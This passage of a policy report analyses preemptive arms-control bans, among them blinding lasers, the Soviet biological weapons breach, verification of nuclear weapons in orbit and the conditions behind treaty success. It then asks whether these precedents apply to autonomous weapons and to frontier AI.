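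The protocol's scope could also narrow as medicine improves. Article 4 covers only sight loss that is irreversible and uncorrectable, with "no prospect of recovery". If surgeons learned to repair laser burns reliably, a weapon that caused only such burns might no longer count as a blinding weapon. Governments would still have to decide whether an injury is correctable when soldiers in poor countries cannot get the treatment.

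Before 1995, general principles had failed to settle whether blinding lasers were legal. US Army lawyers applied the rule against unnecessary suffering when they approved the lasers in 1988, according to their memorandum, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*. They treated Sweden's failed attempts to obtain a ban as evidence for their view, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule if such lasers were already illegal. Other governments' experts disagreed. Captain Crozier had met a similar problem in 1899, when other delegates rejected his proposal to ban all uselessly cruel bullets because they considered it too vague.

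The ICRC had proposed a rule that banned an effect without naming a technology, which is the kind of rule the 2015 critics preferred. They would still have opposed it, because they objected both to banning blinding and to singling out lasers. But the proposal shows that the wording was narrow because governments would not accept a broader rule, not because campaigners were fixated on one device.

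Defenders of the protocol can reply that this wording won consensus. In January 1995 the United States opposed any protocol on lasers, but by October it had joined 43 other countries in approving one based on its own phrase. Fifteen governments said the text was less strict than they had wanted, but none blocked it. According to Arkin, the committee's chairman called the result "a step in the right direction" and expected later conferences to build on it.

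The reply is convincing for Article 1, because the United States could have blocked a stricter version. It is less convincing for the words about optical equipment in Article 3, which delegates added in a single evening and never debated openly. Later conferences have not removed those words. In 2001 states agreed to extend the CCW and its existing protocols to civil wars, for countries that accept the change, but the ban still covers only lasers. It would not cover a device that permanently blinded soldiers by other means, which the first sentence of the ICRC's text would have covered.

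## Why would states obey a ban that nobody inspects?

Outside Antarctica, nobody routinely inspects for compliance with any of the international bans, yet confirmed breaches are rare, probably mainly because governments have had little to gain from cheating. Many of the bans also let states develop and store the weapon, so there is little to breach until someone deploys or uses it. The unverified 1972 convention against biological weapons covered weapons that were attractive and easy to hide, and it failed badly. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

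Negotiators often chose to do without inspection. At Vienna in 1995, they left the production of blinding lasers out of the ban partly because four states said that banning production would require verification. According to Doswald-Beck, the chairman agreed that it would need intrusive checks. Austria proposed a much milder clause, under which parties would have consulted each other about suspected problems. India strongly supported the clause, but the conference ran out of time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol does not require states to disclose what blinding lasers they hold.

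### Six explanations for compliance

Researchers and officials have offered several reasons why states might keep an unverified ban. Each predicts something different about how states will behave.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No wish to cheat | States outside the treaty hold back too | Seabed missiles, bombs in orbit, most environmental warfare |
| Fear of reciprocity | Restraint ends if the enemy cheats or cannot retaliate | Poison gas in the Second World War |
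| Discovery at the moment of use | States may build the weapon but hesitate to use it | Blinding lasers |
| National technical means, such as satellites and radar | States avoid breaches that are large and visible from outside | A large force of orbiting bombs |
| Domestic law and military legal review | Officials stop projects that foreigners could not detect | The US Army's laser rifle |
| Reputation | States give way under criticism, or hide their breaches | Britain's acceptance of the ban on expanding bullets in 1907 |

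States that weren't bound by these treaties offer a test of the first explanation. France never joined the Seabed Treaty or the convention on environmental warfare, yet there is no evidence that it put nuclear weapons on the sea floor or used the environment as a weapon. China launched its first satellite in 1970 but joined the Outer Space Treaty only in 1983, and there is no sign that it put a nuclear weapon in orbit in between. These cases suggest that the weapons had little appeal, though France and China might have acted differently if the superpowers had deployed them first.

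States obey a ban that nobody inspects mainly because they fear that an enemy would respond in kind, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that the 1925 ban on using gas in war would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with gas but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. American policy on space followed similar reasoning. A Johnson administration paper, published by the US State Department, recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space "so long as the USSR refrains from deploying such weapons".

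Reciprocity works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. CNAS argues that states can sometimes learn enough from their own observations, without formal inspection. A large missile silo or a series of rocket launches is hard to hide from satellites and radar. A blinding laser may be easy to hide until someone uses it, but doctors can then examine the victims' eyes. Rainmaking is an exception, since the American cloud seeding over Laos stayed secret for four years.

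Domestic law can restrain a government even without foreign inspectors. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon is lawful, and the United States, which has not joined, carries out similar reviews. But military lawyers can only apply the rules they have. US Army lawyers had approved blinding lasers, and the Pentagon cancelled the laser rifle only after political leaders changed the policy. Legal review also depends on the government telling its lawyers about secret projects and listening to their advice.

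Reputation is a weaker restraint in wartime. CNAS argues that armies at war fear enemy reprisals, not international disapproval. In peacetime, a government that is concerned about its reputation may obey a ban, but it may instead hide a breach more carefully.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological agents and toxins for use as weapons. The ban was not preemptive, because Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War and both superpowers had biological weapons programmes. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

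The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines and worked alongside the defence ministry's laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Some used new genetic engineering methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who once ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax powder within a year in wartime.

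In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this account in 1980 but could not disprove it, and some American scientists found it plausible.

The strongest evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the work to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. The US government still believes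 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why did the Soviet Union cheat on this ban?

Biological weapons were unusually easy to hide. The tanks that grow anthrax bacteria resemble those that make vaccines, and a laboratory can develop a new strain with no visible activity outside. American satellites could photograph suspicious buildings but not what was growing inside them. By contrast, a state that wanted a large force of orbiting bombs would have had to launch them where its rival's radars could detect them.

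Soviet planners also saw more military value in biological weapons than either superpower saw in seabed missiles. Biological weapons could kill people over a wide area, and genetic engineering seemed likely to make them deadlier just as the convention was taking effect. The Soviet programme already had laboratories, staff and supporters in the armed forces, while no comparable organisation depended on putting nuclear missiles on the sea floor.

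Suspicion also gave the Soviet Union a reason to cheat. Alibek said he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false information. If so, fear of reciprocity encouraged cheating instead of deterring it, because Soviet leaders thought they were matching a rival that had already cheated. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but they could also have exposed the Soviet programme.

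The Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention in more ways than it could have broken most of the preemptive bans, because the convention forbids development and storage. It was therefore in breach long before anyone could use the weapons. The laser protocol and the Outer Space Treaty allow development and storage, so the good record of the preemptive bans is partly due to how little they forbid.

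### Can anyone detect a warhead in orbit?

In 1962 American officials secretly debated whether a ban on nuclear weapons in space could be verified, and recent reports about Sputnik-S, Russia's suspected nuclear-armed satellite, have revived the question. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes the 1962 debate using declassified papers. President Kennedy's advisers at first unanimously opposed a ban. They thought that inspectors might find a warhead before launch but would also learn about American spy satellites, and that nobody could detect a warhead in orbit. In July 1962 Kennedy rejected their advice, questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and asked what American systems could detect on their own.

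By October 1963 Kennedy's officials had largely accepted that nobody would inspect satellites. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records that the heads of the American armed forces opposed accepting inspection. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the small number of objects in orbit would provide a check, and said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 appeared. According to the department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the officials also decided that the American statement at the UN should leave room to reopen the question of verification.

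The Joint Chiefs of Staff were still worried about verification during the 1966 treaty negotiations, but the US government did not want foreigners examining its satellites. Its negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, a history based on government archives.

As in 1963, the government judged that a few hidden bombs would not matter and that it would notice a large force. Officials conceded in a memorandum of February 1967 that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The United States planned an interceptor, Program 922, that would have inspected satellites at close range and might have carried detectors for nuclear material. It never flew, because the Vietnam War changed the government's spending priorities.

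Both parts of the government's judgement are less convincing today. Nearly 17,000 satellites and other payloads are now in orbit, so a large number of objects is no longer a warning sign. A single warhead would also matter much more if it were meant to destroy satellites, because one explosion could damage a large share of those in low orbit.

Two recent proposals, both based on computer simulations, would use one satellite to look for a warhead inside another. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, would use natural radiation. The Earth's magnetic field traps very fast protons about 2,000 kilometres up, where the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 orbits. These protons knock neutrons out of the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon, but release very few from the aluminium in an ordinary satellite. The inspecting satellite would carry a detector 30 centimetres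 square to count neutrons coming from the direction of the suspect satellite.

The signal would be faint because the neutrons spread out in all directions, so doubling the distance cuts the count to a quarter. At four kilometres, about 160 neutrons a day would reach the detector, which would register fewer than one a day on average. In about a week it would register an average of five, which gives a 99 per cent chance of registering at least one. Ten such detectors at one kilometre would reach the same chance in about an hour.

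Danagoulian's method would work only in orbits with plenty of fast protons. Shielding the weapon with 20 centimetres of polyethylene would also let through only about 3 per cent of the detectable neutrons, so the detector would have to be about 30 times larger to still finish in a week. But the shield would trap heat, which might make the weapon less reliable.

Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, proposes that the inspector fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at a satellite. If the satellite carried a nuclear warhead, the beam would split uranium or plutonium nuclei and release neutrons. The explosive around the warhead's core would slow some of these neutrons, which helps to distinguish them from the faster ones that the beam knocks out of an ordinary satellite. The range would be 0.7 to 2.9 kilometres, depending on the equipment and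 on whether the inspector followed its target or flew past.

Huber tested the idea on a model of SpaceX's Starlink network, where a state might try to hide a warhead among thousands of similar satellites. A fleet of 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 satellites in five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take only 17 inspectors, and a state that had hidden five warheads would face a 37 per cent risk of discovery. That might deter a government from building an orbital arsenal. But the risk would fall to 9 per cent for a state that had hidden only one warhead, which may be enough for an attack on satellites.

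The scheme would also need a treaty, because an unwilling owner could easily move a satellite away. Owners would have to accept close approaches and keep their satellites in predictable orbits, and engineers would have to build a suitable laser that works in space. Inspection before launch may be easier. Huber calculates that 40 per cent of launch attempts in the year before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature carried spy satellites, compared with about 5 per cent now, so inspections at launch sites would put fewer secrets at risk.

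Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 concluded that no single method was likely to be enough to verify the ban on placing nuclear weapons in outer space. Tracking a satellite does not reveal what it carries, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report on the meeting, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). Many participants thought the expectation of discovery might still deter a state from breaking the ban. Some warned that rivals would dismiss an American-led inspection as rigged. According to Cotterell, a follow-up report in November suggested that states test detection methods together and agree on how to handle disputed evidence.

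### A ban that nobody has tested

A public record with no violations can mean that the ban stopped a government that wanted the weapon, that no government wanted it, or that one cheated without anyone finding out. How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how likely someone was to detect a breach. In 1988 outsiders had strong suspicions about the Soviet biological weapons programme but no proof, although it had been running for more than a decade while the convention was in force.

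Evidence from inside governments can help separate these possibilities. The best evidence is a programme that a government wanted, paid for and then cancelled because of the ban. The US Army's laser rifle comes close, because the army had already ordered it when the Vienna talks began. The American rainmaking programme does not qualify, because it stopped before the treaty on environmental warfare existed.

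Internal legal advice can show whether officials treated a ban as a real limit. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, which Wiesner understood to be for missile defence. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning such a system. The State Department advised internally that it would violate the Outer Space Treaty, according to The Space Review. This is some evidence that the treaty ruled out an option that part of the American government wanted. However, the United States might not have built the system even without the treaty, since a senior defence official had said in 1963 that nobody had a clear idea why the option was needed.

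Legal advice can also show a government stretching a rule. Later in 1967, when the Soviet Union tested missiles that entered orbit briefly, State Department officials argued internally that the treaty also covered partial orbits. The administration overruled them. The department later said that even a test with a nuclear warhead would not have been a violation, because a true orbital weapon would stay in space for longer. The administration needed Soviet help to finish the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and The Space Review concludes that this need influenced its interpretation of the ban more than the text did.

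Budgets are useful evidence of whether a ban worked because a government usually has to pay for a weapon it wants. If spending on a banned weapon falls sharply after the ban while spending on similar lawful weapons continues, the ban probably had an effect. If the weapon was never funded, the ban probably had little to stop. But secret programmes can hide their costs, as the Soviet Union did by placing part of its biological weapons work in a supposedly civilian organisation. Historians also have far more internal records from Washington than from Moscow or Beijing, so they can judge American restraint much better than Soviet or Chinese restraint.

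## Which conditions made agreement possible?

States agreed to ban a technology early mainly when the countries best able to build it expected to lose little, usually because something else could do the same job. This was not always enough. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which neither had much use for, but ten years of talks did not produce one.

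Three comparative studies try to explain why some bans succeed and others fail. All three give great weight to a weapon's usefulness, but they rely on few cases and sometimes disagree about whether a particular weapon was useful.

### Three lists of conditions

Sean Watts, a law professor, surveyed attempts to regulate about a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons. He looked for features of the weapons themselves that made states accept or resist limits, and settled on six: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

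Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most to whether states agree to ban it. States rarely give up a weapon that can reach otherwise protected enemies or win a war. They also resist banning weapons they have already deployed widely. The same is true of disruptive weapons that threaten the existing military or social order, such as the crossbow, which let a common soldier kill an armoured knight. But states readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, because ordinary field surgery could not treat the wounds. Notoriety also makes a ban easier, and campaigners can build it over many years. The record on novelty is mixed, since states accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons.

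The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) studied only bans, mainly to judge whether one on autonomous weapons could work. She counted a ban as successful if states adopted it and it limited use of the weapon. From commonly cited cases she drew eight traits that make success more likely:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate, because soldiers cannot aim it at a military target or control its effects.
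- It is ineffective.
- Armies have other ways to achieve the same objective.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules cover the same weapon or a similar one.
- The public is concerned and campaigners are active.
- Enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

Crootof does not rank these traits, but she doubts that an accusation of unnecessary suffering helps much by itself, since nearly every campaign makes it. Most of the failed bans she examined concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to do their job. In a later article, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof merged her list with Watts's. She explained the laser ban partly by the fact that governments already understood what the weapon would do, and therefore what they were giving up, even though no army had used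 it in combat.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's CNAS study of arms control builds on both lists and examines whether states want a limit and whether it can work. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and "horrible" includes danger to civilians and political stability as well as the suffering of soldiers. A limit can work when the line is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can see what the others are doing, and only a few states need to agree. The 1930 treaty rules on submarines were impractical because they required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, which was rarely possible in wartime.

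Scharre and Lamberth also compiled a table of more than forty attempts at arms control, beginning with ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the superpowers held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

### The conditions, case by case

The table below shows which of eight conditions held for the main preemptive bans and for two attempts that produced no treaty. "High value" means the military or commercial value that governments expected at the time. "Leading powers in favour" means most of the states best able to develop the technology supported the proposed ban. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts or the condition held only in part. Many of the ratings are debatable.

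| Case | High value | Substitute available | Clear line | Leading powers in favour | Existing forum | Organised campaign | Shock | Industry with money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No | Treaty |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Five-year treaty |
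| Bombing from balloons, 1907 | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Yes | No | No | No | Treaty that most great powers did not join |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Treaty |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Treaty |
| Seabed, 1971 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Treaty |
| All new weapons of mass destruction, 1975 | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
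| Environmental warfare, 1977 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Treaty |
| Radiological weapons, 1979 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Treaty |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Non-binding declaration |
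| Geoengineering, 2010 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Non-binding decision |
| Gene drives, 2018 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Non-binding conditions |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2018 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No worldwide treaty |

In all seven cases where a treaty had the support of most leading powers, a substitute for the technology existed, and none of the seven technologies clearly had a high expected value. These conditions are more informative than the support itself, because states join the treaties they favour. The two balloon bans come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same kind of conference in the same city considered almost the same rule eight years apart. The main change by the second conference was that airships had begun to look useful, and the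 leading air powers turned against the ban.

Every failed attempt had an existing forum, so having one was not enough to produce agreement. A forum can still save time. The ICRC had none for its laser proposal and had to wait until states agreed to review the CCW. Campaigns and shocks were neither necessary nor sufficient. States reached agreement on Antarctica and the seabed without either, while cloning and heritable editing had both but got no worldwide treaty. A campaign mattered most for lasers, where it helped change the American position.

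No large private industry stood to lose from any of the seven treaties. Companies had more at stake in geoengineering and genome editing, but so did patients, researchers and people with moral objections, so the table cannot isolate the effect of commercial interests. Business interests can also favour restraint, as when gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year halt to heritable editing.

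Clear limits seem to matter more for getting governments to comply with a ban than for getting them to agree to it. The limits on environmental warfare were vague enough for governments with different aims to accept them. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that early bans refer to a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details are likely to change.

### Useful weapons that states restrained

States sometimes give up useful weapons, and chemical weapons are the usual example. According to the CNAS study, even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. Yet most armies have obeyed the ban, which the study attributes to the suffering gas causes, fear of retaliation and a very old taboo against poison. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* likewise argues that military effectiveness is not the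 only influence on such choices.

Anti-personnel landmines are a less secure example. They help a weaker army defend a border, yet by 2022, 164 states had joined the 1997 treaty banning them, though not the United States, Russia or China. Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion, suspended its participation on 17 July 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law*. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal the same year. Many members may have accepted the ban because they did not expect to need mines, and some changed their minds when that expectation changed.

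Neither ban was preemptive. Among the early bans, the Antarctic Treaty is the best example of states holding back from something they wanted. But they kept their territorial claims, so they gave up much less than the land was worth.

### The failed treaty on radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The UN included such weapons in its 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, but governments saw little use for them. In 1970 the disarmament committee in Geneva endorsed a Dutch assessment that radiological warfare had little practical significance. The committee also accepted that laser weapons did not yet need its attention, according to *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski 2011), a history by a former secretary of the negotiating body.

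Interest revived as nuclear power spread radioactive material to more countries. On 10 July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft treaty. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, gave the example of an army scattering material from spent reactor fuel to make land impassable or drive people out of a town, according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979).

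The draft would have banned development, production, possession and use, which was more than the orbit, seabed or laser bans covered. It defined the weapon as a device or material "specifically designed" to cause harm by spreading radioactivity. A separate clause prohibited deliberately spreading any other radioactive material to cause harm, so a state could not evade the ban by claiming it had designed the material for another purpose. A committee of experts would have examined suspected violations, and states could have complained to the Security Council. Fisher hoped negotiators might finish in time for that autumn's General Assembly.

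Other governments accepted the draft as a basis for talks, but some wanted it to cover every weapon that uses radiation, and others wanted it to include commitments on nuclear disarmament. Sweden proposed banning attacks on civilian nuclear plants, which could also spread radioactivity. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made this proposal more urgent for some states, but opponents said the ban would enlarge the treaty and prolong the talks.

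According to Zaleski, negotiators dealing with the Swedish proposal discussed weapons and attacks on plants separately in 1982 and 1983, combined them from 1984, and separated them again in 1987. By 1989 they had made no substantive progress on either, and the draft never became a treaty.

The seabed and environmental treaties also began as joint US-Soviet drafts restricting weapons of little value. But the two governments co-chaired the committee that handled those treaties, while the committee that replaced it in 1979 had a rotating chair. US-Soviet relations also collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, which probably weakened the two governments' push for a quick result.

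The low value of radiological weapons may itself have been an obstacle. If few governments feared them, governments risked little by delaying and could hold out for something they cared about more. The cloning talks failed in a similar way, because many governments cared more about embryo research than about a quick ban on cloned babies.

### A ban on weapons nobody had invented

In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all new types of weapons of mass destruction. Its draft left negotiators to define them later. The following year Soviet diplomats suggested possibilities including rays that affect the blood, very low-frequency sound that damages internal organs, and weapons that alter heredity. A revised draft in 1977 listed particle beams, infrasound, electromagnetic radiation and radiological weapons.

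Western governments were willing to ban particular weapons as scientists identified them, but not an open-ended class of weapons. The United States insisted on a definite scope and adequate verification. The General Assembly could not reconcile the two positions, and in both 1977 and 1978 it adopted a resolution from each side. In July 1979 East Germany still hoped the radiological draft would be a first step towards the wider ban, according to the Committee on Disarmament's meeting record, *CD/PV.41*. In 1981 experts told the negotiators that nobody had reported any new weapon of this kind.

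This failure supports part of Jensen's argument in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (2015) that most early bans are premature. He argues that states usually need to see how a weapon works before they can regulate it well, and that the existing law of war can guide its development in the meantime. He treats the laser ban as a rare exception. The Soviet proposal fits his argument because governments could not tell what they would be giving up. His own example of balloons fits less well, because existing law did not stop air forces from destroying cities after the early ban lapsed.

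### When a weapon's power wins support for a ban

A weapon that is expected to be powerful is usually hard to ban, but states that think they would be its victims can support a ban. Britain backed the 1907 balloon ban because it was concerned for its navy, and it tried to abolish submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 for much the same reason.

Watts finds that attempts at preemptive bans rarely succeed when a dominant power is trying to preserve its lead, because its rivals want the weapon for the same reason the dominant power fears it. A ban has a better chance if each state fears the others' use of the weapon more than it values its own. It also helps if no state has the weapon yet, which was Howard Taubenfeld's argument for negotiating early on weather control.

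### How reliable are the comparisons?

The CNAS study builds on the other two, so the three do not independently confirm one another. They also disagree about basic facts. Watts describes chemical weapons as never effective enough to matter much, so the ban on them fits his theory, while Crootof says they proved useful in many situations and therefore has to treat the ban as an exception. A weapon can seem useless because armies have rarely used it, even if the ban is why they rarely did.

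The studies also disagree about what counts as success. CNAS records Japan's early controls on firearms as a success that lasted about 250 years, while Jensen says they failed after a short time. CNAS calls the biological weapons ban generally successful, with some exceptions, but one of those exceptions was the largest biological weapons programme in history. It also counts the seabed and environmental treaties as successes, although it defines a successful agreement as one that restrains states, and there is little evidence that either treaty did.

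The choice of cases creates another bias, because researchers tend to study famous bans and famous failures. The CNAS table, for example, leaves out the radiological draft. Technologies that nobody tried to ban are missing too. Watts and Crootof also rely mostly on weapons that armies had already used, so some of their conditions are hard to apply before a weapon has been used. For example, doctors cannot easily say whether a wound is treatable before anyone has suffered it.

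There are also too few cases to separate the conditions statistically. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only fourteen cases. Some of those cases are closely related, since the same two superpowers negotiated the orbit, seabed and environmental treaties within about fifteen years. Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon.

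Records from before a ban are better evidence of a weapon's military value than later judgements, which may be influenced by how well the treaty worked. In a 1962 statement, the Pentagon played down the military value of nuclear weapons in orbit, and Kissinger did the same for rainmaking in a 1974 memorandum, both before the treaties were agreed.

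## Do these precedents carry over to AI?

The precedents support a ban on a narrow use of AI that governments hardly want, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. They give much less reason to expect that states will stop companies from building more capable general AI, because governments and investors hope to gain a great deal from it.

Campaigners have already tried to copy a preemptive ban for one kind of AI. In 2015 Human Rights Watch proposed the blinding laser protocol as the model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, members of the convention that includes the protocol ended a review conference without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

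### The 2015 dispute over "killer robots"

A fully autonomous weapon would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch saw five parallels between such weapons and blinding lasers, beginning with a moral one. The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, appeals to humanity and the public conscience to protect people in cases no treaty covers. Speakers at the Vienna conference had called blinding lasers inhumane and abhorrent, and Human Rights Watch argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill also offends the public conscience. It also thought that both weapons threatened civilians, and that autonomous weapons would be more dangerous because they would struggle to tell fighters from bystanders.

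The third parallel was the risk that the weapons would spread. The ICRC had told the Vienna conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Participants at one of its earlier expert meetings thought rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this risk helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. More than 3,000 AI and robotics experts similarly warned in an open letter in July 2015 that cheap autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

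Sweden already considered blinding lasers illegal in 1994 but wanted a treaty anyway, because a general principle could not settle the status of a new weapon. Human Rights Watch thought autonomous weapons needed a specific rule for the same reason. It also responded to fears that a ban would hold back useful technology. The laser protocol had not stopped the use of lasers to guide weapons or correct eyesight, and Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones.

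Crootof replied that November. She found that only one of the twelve conditions in her combined list, an active campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies were already using weapons that could select and attack targets, and some of these weapons did things nothing else could, such as reacting faster than a person. A robot that fires ordinary bullets causes ordinary wounds, so the argument from cruelty did not apply as it had to lasers. Violations would also be hard to identify, because governments disagreed on what "fully" autonomous meant and an outsider could not easily tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

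Human Rights Watch had conceded the most important difference, that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare while autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof objected that the memorandum did not address how the same difference would affect governments' willingness to give the weapons up. Both points can be true, because a weapon's potential to transform war makes it more dangerous, which strengthens the case for a ban, but also gives governments more reason to refuse one.

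The five parallels show that campaigners could reuse the arguments of 1995. It is less clear how much those arguments achieved at the time, because the Pentagon had also found no military need for the laser.

The two sides agreed on the next step, a formal group of experts under the CCW. Crootof thought states might regulate what they would not prohibit, as they had with nuclear weapons. She wrote that they would ideally negotiate a new framework convention, with protocols on accountability, proliferation and other subjects.

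### What happened in Geneva

CCW members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. Human Rights Watch wanted them to agree on a negotiating mandate at their December 2016 review conference and finish a protocol within a year or two. That conference set up the expert group, which first met in 2017. Governments endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019, and in 2023 they asked the group to work out the elements of a possible agreement before the next review conference, in November 2026.

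During the talks on autonomous weapons, armies began to use weapons close to those under discussion. Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones that can follow a target on their own during the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. An operator often picks the target first, so many of these drones are not fully autonomous by Human Rights Watch's definition. Outsiders can rarely tell how much the software decided in a particular strike.

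Support for new rules was broad. A UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 on the subject in November 2026, according to Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026). Halfway through the review conference, 98 states backed a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended on 21 November with a promise of further talks to develop new rules within two years. The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'*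 (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs a campaigning research organisation, blamed the consensus rule and urged states to move the issue to another forum. The rule certainly mattered, since a majority vote could have opened negotiations. But the laser talks succeeded under the same rule in 1995 because the United States changed its mind. In 2026 several large arms producers objected, and they had much more invested in autonomous weapons than the Pentagon had in its laser rifle.

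Moving to another forum has produced treaties before. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably begin without the states most likely to use them. Human Rights Watch expects the stigma of a ban to influence even states that stay out. That is possible, but it would take years to show.

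Crootof's forecast has therefore held so far. The outcome does not show which of her conditions mattered most, because the weapons were all useful, hard to define and partly in service, and the war in Ukraine made them more valuable. It is also weak evidence about narrower rules, since a government that rejects a general treaty on autonomous weapons might still accept, for example, a ban on machines that hunt people. Any agreement that states reach by 2028 will mostly regulate weapons that armies already have, so autonomous weapons are no longer a good test of whether a preemptive ban on AI can work.

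### Who cites the precedents for frontier AI?

The draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues cites older agreements as precedents, article by article. It uses the laser protocol only to support the basic idea of banning something that does not yet exist. Its practical provisions draw on agreements about weapons that states already had. The surprise inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The numerical limits follow a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which set limits low enough that navies had to scrap existing ships.

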